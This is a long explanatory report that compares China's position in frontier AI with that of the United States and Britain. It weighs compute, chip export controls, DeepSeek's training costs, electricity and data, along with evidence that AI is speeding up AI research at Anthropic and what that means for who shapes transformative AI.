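# China's Place in AI Development Compared with the United States and the United Kingdom, and Who Shapes Transformative AI

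## What is being compared, and what "transformative AI" means

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and nearly all are American or Chinese. The American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are mostly in and around Silicon Valley. The Chinese companies include large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and a handful of start-ups, of which DeepSeek is the best known abroad. Britain has one laboratory at that level, the American-owned Google DeepMind in London.

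Governments compare their standing in AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons. But much of the interest comes from the possibility that AI might one day change the world about as much as farming or the steam engine did. If it does, who builds it and who gets to use it will matter a great deal.

### Transformative AI

"Transformative AI" is the name for AI of that kind. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was explaining why Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker where he worked, was about to make AI a priority. He knew that the definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a more concrete test, which AI passes by meeting any one of these conditions:

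- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the work that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly what a human would cost.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky compared transformative AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, so a system could be one without being the other. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to set off another industrial revolution would be transformative even if it were useless at most ordinary jobs.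 An AGI that sat unused in a laboratory would not be transformative under Karnofsky's short definition.

The word has since come to be used more loosely. Consultancies, for example, call AI transformative when it is changing banking. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels to make the term more precise. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group, however motivated, could undo it with the knowledge and resources of the time. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only the radical level matches Karnofsky's meaning, which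 this report uses from here on.

The level of transformation matters when comparing countries. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI surveillance or drone swarms could be narrowly transformative with no further technical progress, if states used them widely enough. A country could then permanently change policing or warfare without having the best model. They expected radical transformation to come from systems that can do most economically relevant tasks or automate a large part of science. Having the best models should matter most for radical transformation, though people disagree about how much.

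### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given date. Companies mostly don't disclose how they make theirs. DeepSeek has published unusually full accounts, so its V3 model of December 2024 is a useful example, though it is now old.

Developers begin with pre-training. They split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions slightly. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for just under two months.

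Post-training then turns this predictor of text into something useful. Developers show the model worked examples and, increasingly, also use reinforcement learning, an automated form of trial and error. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes DeepSeek's version, in which the model attempts each question many times. A program scores the attempts, for instance by checking the final answer to a maths problem or running code against tests. The developers compare each score with the average for that question, adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and repeat this thousands of times.

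All of this takes compute, the usual word for the computing power that trains and runs models. A standard estimate for pre-training multiplies six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations

That was modest even then. The model database of Epoch AI, a research institute, lists 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, about 150 times as much, though Epoch marks the operation count as speculative. The links between chips matter as well as their speed, because thousands of chips have to work together on one model. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the industry analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), explains that the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market, had the same computing power but slower links between chips. Leading chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked and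 very fast kind that China makes only in small quantities.

The next input is data, much of which is text from the public web that developers in any country can collect. Good examples for post-training are harder to get, and developers now get many of them from other models. According to Epoch, one late stage of training for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, used about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 came from an earlier version of R1.

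Researchers matter because better methods can make up for having fewer chips, up to a point. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek's V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks (standard tests for models), and Epoch attributes the difference mainly to V3's better design. According to Patel and colleagues, a DeepSeek team spent several months developing one part of that design, a way of storing the context of a conversation in far less memory. But researchers also need chips to test which of their ideas work.

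The last point of comparison is use, or running models for customers. This takes the same sort of chips as training, so a company short of chips has to choose between serving its users and building its next model. Revenue from use also pays for everything else.

### Whose model is it?

Comparing these inputs by country is harder because some models, such as Google DeepMind's, can't be assigned to just one. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, its own research group in California. Google DeepMind still has its headquarters in London, but Google provides the money and the data centres.

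Epoch's database lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, yet Epoch also writes that every model at the frontier since 2023 "has been developed in the United States". That claim depends on counting models by who owns the developer, because at least one model that took the lead was partly British. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days earlier, scored about 150. Ownership is probably the better guide to who can give the laboratory orders, but it is a worse guide to where the skilled people live or which government could inspect their work. How much influence Britain gets from this is a separate question.

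Other models are even harder to assign to a single country, and national totals hide much of this overlap. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two of Meta's Llama models among those it started from. The Llama-based versions are therefore American models with further training by a Chinese company. DeepSeek released them as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so a company in London could be using one today.

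### From DeepMind's sale to DeepSeek-R1

In 2014 the American company Google bought DeepMind, Britain's strongest AI laboratory, for $500 million by Karnofsky's figure. Most governments had not yet taken much interest in AI. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go comes from China, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

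In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University, tried to measure China's AI capabilities as distinct from its plans. He scored China and the United States on hardware, data, research and their commercial AI sectors. China got 17 points and the United States 33, with China ahead only in access to data.

Two events in late 2022 shaped the current competition. In October the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, the first of a series of export controls. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and demand for those chips rose sharply.

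DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the US restricted their export to China. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, which scored higher on six of the eleven benchmarks with scores for both. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60. A claim that R1 had cost only $6 million to train spread worldwide, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, this was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history.

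The $6 million figure often given for DeepSeek's R1 is the cost of training V3, its base model. DeepSeek published that cost, $5.576 million, a month before R1 came out. It gave no cost for R1's extra training until September 2025, when Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported a further $294,000. Both figures are chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

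| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: first reinforcement learning run (R1-Zero) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

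DeepSeek's reported training cost appears plausible, at least for V3, although some people suspected the company of lying. Epoch calculated that the stated chip-hours would be enough for the stated amount of training if the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical maximum speed. That is unimpressive, so if anything the reported cost looks high.

The figure leaves out nearly everything else a company pays for. DeepSeek said openly that it excluded earlier research and test runs, and the figure also omits salaries, overheads and the cost of owning the chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open American model, gives a sense of how much computing test runs add. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, the model's developers tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training.

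Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. They thought DeepSeek shared access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation with the hedge fund. If so, the V3 run used about 4% of them. These are outside estimates. They also suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because the figure would reveal a larger stock of chips, but the figure DeepSeek later disclosed was small, which is some evidence against this.

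The fair comparison is between final training runs. V3's cost under $6 million, while the run for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from six months earlier, cost tens of millions. That is a large saving, but Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, so some of the saving would have come anyway.

Within days, people drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's R1 about the export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that R1 made the controls more important. He runs Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepSeek, so he had an interest in the answer. R1 was a poor test of the controls because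 DeepSeek trained it mainly on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States tightened the rules in 2023.

### Where opinion divides

Since then, three main views have emerged. The first is that the United States will keep its lead because computing power is decisive and America has far more of it. The second is that China is already level, or close enough that it will overtake. The third is that having the best model matters less than people think, and that the country that uses AI most widely will gain the most. The same facts can support more than one view. Almost two years after R1, 80,000 Hours estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones, with roughly a sixteenth of the computing power. Some readers may find the short lag more striking, and others the shortage of computing power. People disagree about whether the gap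 is closing, whether China can make or obtain enough chips, and how far its developers depend on learning from American models. They also disagree about where the money and the best researchers are going, whether Britain or any other country can affect the outcome, and whether companies or governments will make the final decisions.

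## The case that the United States leads and will shape transformative AI

The argument that America will stay ahead begins with computing power. Models have improved as developers used more of it, and US companies have several times as much as Chinese ones. Their models also earn more money, which buys more chips. And AI has begun to do some of the work of AI research, so the companies with the best models and the most chips may improve faster than everyone else. If so, a lead of a few months could grow too large for anyone to close before transformative AI arrives. The argument depends most on this claim about AI research, which has the least evidence.

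### From computing power to a lead

*Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the United States will lead because it has more computing power. The essay defends *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, against readers who thought it underrated China. In the scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. It expected those shares to hold through 2027, even allowing for smuggling and China's own chip production.

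In the scenario, five times as many chips give the United States a lead of only a few months, because many companies share each country's chips and a frontier model depends on how much compute one project can use. The group estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The scenario has China pool its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15–20%, only one and a half to two times as much. The group considers this generous to China, because the scenario assumes that China centralises almost completely while America barely does so and keeps enforcing its export controls badly.

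Some readers replied that China has more talented people. It graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as America. The AI Futures Project answered that America recruits from the whole world, that research secrets leak quickly, and that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model of AI research, a workforce a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds progress up only 25 times. It concluded that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would hardly matter. That doesn't quite follow, because if each doubling of talent speeds research up by the same factor, then by those numbers four times the talent could speed it up by as much as 1.9 times.

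American companies can also pay for more chips as their revenue grows. Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

This case depends on transformative AI arriving soon. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027–2028, and it accepts that China will be in a strong position if that period comes in the 2030s. By then China may have plenty of domestically made chips, and its abundant electricity would matter more.

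### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* describes a much longer lead. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and outlines two ways the competition might stand by then.

In the first scenario, the US government has stopped China from smuggling chips and renting them in foreign data centres, and has tightened controls on chip-making machines. It has also curbed distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030.

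In the second scenario, the US government hasn't acted or has loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap, adequate systems abroad. China may then gain more from AI than America does. Anthropic thinks model quality matters most, but it concedes in this scenario that the country with the best models could still lose.

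Anthropic wrote that acting now may make it possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, but gave no calculation for that range. At the time, it estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead, so the lead would have to grow considerably to reach that range.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Tighter chip controls would slow its rivals, a crackdown on distillation would protect its own product, and government help for American AI exports would bring it customers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in November that the company was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

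Anthropic gives other reasons. It fears that AI will let authoritarian governments carry out surveillance and repression without the people they have always needed to do it. It also argues that a very close race would push companies and governments to neglect safety, and that America could negotiate better with China from a clear lead. These may well be its real reasons, but its commercial interest favors the same policies, so we can't tell from the policies which matters more. The AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell models, wants the same chip controls enforced, and this gives the argument some support. That group says it would be happiest if both countries stopped racing.

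### Why the same lag can be a bigger gap

Anthropic expects the lead to grow because research, like training, takes compute. As models do more of that research, a company with more chips and better models should find improvements faster and use them to build still better models.

China can stay the same number of months behind the United States while the gap in capability grows. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale, the best Chinese model scores 94, and both countries gain 12 points a year, so China is six months behind. Now suppose AI research assistants double America's pace to 24 points a year. If China's pace also doubles six months later, China stays six months behind, but the gap settles at 12 points instead of 6 because both countries now make twice as much progress in six months.

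If China's pace never doubles, the gap keeps growing:

| Months after the US pace doubles | US score | Chinese score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 124 | 106 | 18 | 9 |
| 18 | 136 | 112 | 24 | 12 |
| 24 | 148 | 118 | 30 | 15 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the lag is slow to reflect a growing gap in capability. The lag doesn't change for the first six months, even though the gap in capability doubles, because China is still repeating progress that America made before it sped up. In this example, the lag reaches the low end of Anthropic's range after 18 months and the high end after three and a half years. A lead of a year or more by 2028 is therefore possible, but only if the acceleration is large, lasts, and stays mostly in America.

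A lead of a few months can matter a lot if a new ability appears in that time. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. By Anthropic's account, the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government with first access to such a model could use it to attack others' software before they had repaired it.

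### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The laboratories report that AI does a large and growing share of their research work. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six times as many hours as the employees by August. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a human to respond. Figures like these show how much the companies use AI, but progress could still be no faster than before.

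Anthropic's own estimates of its pace were more cautious for most of the year. In a public report in August, it described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In late September, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

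The best outside measurement so far came on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* notes that METR considered this share very uncertain.

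The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, and its staff disagreed. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

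Still, the newer evidence points towards a doubling. In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's share sale prospectus says the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling that AI could plausibly explain. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met that threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

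### Will the acceleration feed itself?

A doubling is not enough for the strongest version of the American case, in which each improvement makes the next one come faster. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight colleagues tried to work out when that would happen. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding researchers and chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

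return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first at about 1, because algorithms and the resources going into research have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at about 6.5, so the condition holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported in the spring that AI made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is roughly 9% a point, below the 15% required.

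This is weak reassurance. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true number lower still. But they also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, the return to research doubles, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model have since told METR that it makes them about 12 times as productive, twice what they reported for an earlier model a few months before. By the formula, that jump would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. These are informal polls, though, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

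Cotra explains why researchers might need such a large boost just to double overall progress. Capability comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If each had supplied half of past progress and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about nine times the labour. The boost then has to keep growing to hold that pace, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but her reasoning also implies that progress would slow again if AI stopped becoming more useful to researchers.

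METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that speed alone doesn't settle whether progress is feeding itself, because progress can be rapid without feeding itself and can begin to feed itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the feedback. It would also make chips more valuable, so America might keep its lead without any runaway progress. AI might also improve quickly only at certain tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A country could then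 be far ahead at writing software without being close to a new industrial revolution.

### Would the acceleration stay in America?

The American lead will grow only if Chinese developers also miss out on the acceleration. The AI Futures Project gives a reason to doubt that they would, arguing that companies constantly learn each other's methods from published papers, from the models themselves and from researchers they hire away. It says this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories already use American models in their own research. If that continues, China may speed up a few months after America does, and the gap between them may stay about the same.

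METR found that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were internal and unreleased. Chinese developers can't rent or distil models that only Anthropic can use, although they might steal them. Comparisons of released models would also miss much of a lead built on internal ones. But METR examined only one company, so its results don't establish whether Chinese laboratories, or even other American ones, have also sped up. Cunningham and colleagues expect that small differences in skill could become large differences in power between companies as well as countries, so Anthropic could pull away from its American rivals as easily as from DeepSeek.

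## The case that China is level or will overtake

People who doubt that America will stay ahead make two claims. The first is that China has already drawn level, or so nearly that the gap doesn't matter. The second is that China is behind now but will overtake America, because it builds power stations much faster and may learn to make advanced chips after 2030. The first claim depends on how good today's models are, while the second depends mostly on when transformative AI arrives, so the second could be right even if the first is wrong.

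### Is China already level?

The claim that China is level rests on test scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites two. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15% earlier in the year. Stanford also found that American and Chinese models had swapped places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. If so, a small American lead on a given day may only reflect who released a model last. Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) similarly said in September that China "appears to be erasing the U.S. lead".

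Most people who argue that China has caught up with the United States or will overtake it still accept that some gap remains. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese research academy for information technology, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. A model would need those abilities to do research on its own, so China may be further behind than the percentages suggest in the area that matters most to the American case.

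### Many strong developers

Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that comparing the best model from each country overlooks how many companies each has making competitive models. Three companies compete at the American frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of companies making competitive models, including some unexpected ones, such as the food-delivery company Meituan. It released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month the model had reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

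Gul concludes that China has "no single point of failure", because if one or two companies fall behind, others will keep the country near the frontier. He also thinks different Chinese companies might each beat the American leaders at one thing, though perhaps none will ever beat them at everything. He thinks ByteDance has beaten them at video generation with Seedance.

Having many developers probably protects China from one company's mistakes, but nearly all of them share one weakness, a shortage of advanced chips. Meituan is a partial exception, because it trained its LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips. Dozens of companies also divide a small supply of chips, whereas in the AI Futures Project's scenario China pools its chips in one national project.

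OpenRouter's rankings are also weaker evidence of these models' quality than they look, because they measure usage, which depends on price as well as quality. Specialist companies could win many markets, but leading in video generation would do little to automate science or most jobs. Some of these companies may even reflect waste. The speaker in an interview published by Harvard Kennedy School warned that China's national technology campaigns can lead to "reckless investment and overcapacity".

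### What Chinese developers expect

Some of China's leading developers have been more cautious than the headlines. On January 10, 2026, several of them spoke at a summit in Beijing organised by Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu, also called Z.ai. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years (2029 to 2031).

Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20% and said that even this was "already very optimistic", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Liu's analysis for CNN, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, instead quotes him as saying "below 20 percent", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also gives less than 20%.

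Lin's main reason was compute. He guessed that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China. He said American companies put a huge amount of theirs into research for the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute to deliver what it had already promised. He saw some hope in scarcity, because a team with few chips has to design its models and systems to work well together.

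Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". He said Chinese companies copy a new discovery quickly and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. But he said China still had to make better lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. It also needed more business customers willing to pay for AI and more researchers willing to take risks on unproven ideas. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said the gap "might still be widening". Chinese companies looked strong among open-weight models, he said, but the Americans mostly kept their models closed.

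These are the views of a few people, and they came before several strong Chinese releases. It's hard to say which way the speakers' interests pushed them. The moderator ended by calling for more capital and compute for the industry, and modest forecasts support that case. But Lin remarked that speakers at such an event weren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. Tang, at least, doesn't seem to have changed his mind much. In October he still thought China had to catch up in high-end chips and basic model design and needed more breakthroughs of its own.

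### Electricity

The argument that China will later overtake begins with electricity, because AI data centres use so much of it. The Chinese figures below come from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The American figures come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026) and *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The data centre projections are from the research firm BloombergNEF, as reported in The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk*.

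| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,575 TWh | about 4,260 TWh |
| Growth in generation | 4.8% in 2025 | 1.1% in 2026 and 2.6% in 2027 (forecast) |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | 53 GW |
| Data centres' share of growth in demand, 2024–2030 (projected) | 6% | 38% |
| Data centres' share of total demand by 2030 (projected) | 2% | almost 7% |

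China's electricity generation rose by about 480 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 480 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2025. That is roughly three times the increase the EIA expects in America over 2026 and 2027 combined. It could run about 55 gigawatts (GW) of data centres around the clock, although homes, factories and electric cars used most of it.

The difference in capacity, the most that power stations can produce, is even larger but less informative, because almost half of China's capacity is now wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum much of the time. WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) reports that capacity grew 10.9% in the year to October 2026. But the average plant ran for 214 fewer hours in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

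China plans to add another 1,500 GW of power capacity between 2026 and 2030, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. American developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, but 28% of that was batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it.

American companies also have trouble getting connected to the grid. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes the delays at PJM, which runs the grid that serves northern Virginia's data centres. A new power station on PJM's grid took less than two years to go from application to operation in 2008 and more than eight in 2025. The article also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 GW short of power by 2028. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres, said in January 2026 that the world might soon make more chips than anyone outside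 China could switch on.

### What power can't replace

Either chips or power supply, whichever runs out first, limits how much computing a data centre can do. In the United States that limit may increasingly be power, but in China it is chips, so building more power stations there adds little computing capacity.

Abundant electricity helps China use less efficient chips. Huawei links hundreds of its Ascend chips into systems that compete with Nvidia's but use much more electricity. Chinese data centres pay about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc bùng nổ năng lượng nhằm san lấp khoảng cách AI*, which retells a Nikkei Asia report. At those prices, a chip that used three times as much electricity for the same work would cost no more to power. But China would still have to make or buy enough of these chips.

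In December 2026, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argued that the supply of advanced chips and memory limits China's compute, and that extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of them. She was answering people who say that America can't slow its AI development because China would catch up.

She gives two other reasons to discount China's total. One is that China has less electricity per person than America, which doesn't seem very relevant because a data centre's supply doesn't depend on how much each citizen uses. The other is that industry takes almost two-thirds of the electricity. This is a better point, but the government controls the power companies and could give data centres priority.

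Recent Chinese statistics fit Qian's main argument. Internet data services used 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, according to etnet's *能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). That was 41% more than a year earlier but only about 1% of the country's electricity consumption. If power were the main limit, China could ease it by diverting a small share of its electricity from other uses.

An example from the other side of the argument also supports her. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, published in the state-run Global Times, Li (2026) wrote that electricity may be one of the biggest factors in the race. Li visited Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips made in China, and reported that it could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for running models. By that figure, China would need 10 to 20 such clusters to serve its present users, not counting any needed for training new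 models.

Chinese laboratories have learned to work despite the shortage. Alvin Wang Graylin, in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), calls it "a managed condition rather than a crisis". But he adds that engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to Chinese chips, so the shortage leaves China's researchers with less time as well as less compute.

### Data

In 2018, Jeffrey Ding compared China with the United States and put China ahead only in data. People who think China still has this advantage point to the state's surveillance system, and to China's access to foreign websites while outsiders can't see much of what is on Chinese apps.

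Qian doubts that this helps much with frontier models. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries do most of their pre-training on the same, mostly Western, internet. Apps such as WeChat block outside programs from collecting their content, but this also keeps out other Chinese companies, and Chinese companies have little reason to trade data with each other. Any advantage from WeChat's data would therefore go to its owner, Tencent, rather than to Chinese developers in general.

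Raw data is also becoming less important. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised material, which is hard to produce from surveillance video. According to Qian, the Chinese industry that produces such material is at a very early stage compared with the American one. Surveillance data could still help with narrowly transformative uses, such as policing.

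### Why the date matters

Qian's argument is about the near future, and even the AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position if the crucial period comes in the 2030s. Two people who agree on every figure above could still disagree about who will lead if one expects transformative AI in 2028 and the other in the mid-2030s.

The table shows how fast China's compute would have to grow to match America's by three dates if China has a sixteenth as much at the end of 2026, as 80,000 Hours estimated. The two growth rates for America are invented. The lower one represents a future in which power shortages slow its growth.

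| China matches US compute by the end of | China's yearly growth if the US total doubles each year | China's yearly growth if the US total grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 8-fold | 6-fold |
| 2030 | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| 2034 | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold |

If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, China almost certainly won't have as much compute as America. To catch up by then, its compute would have to grow eightfold a year. Even with a serious American power shortage, it would have to grow sixfold. China could still overtake with less compute, since its models are already closer to America's than its stock of chips would suggest. But it would probably have to discover a much better method before anyone else, and Yao thought Chinese researchers were still too cautious for that.

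China has a much better chance if the date is 2034. It would still need to double or nearly triple its compute every year for eight years, which is hard without better lithography machines. But if it solves that problem in the early 2030s, it could power the new chips more easily than America. Lin's 20% covers only the period up to 2031, so he might have given a higher figure for 2034.

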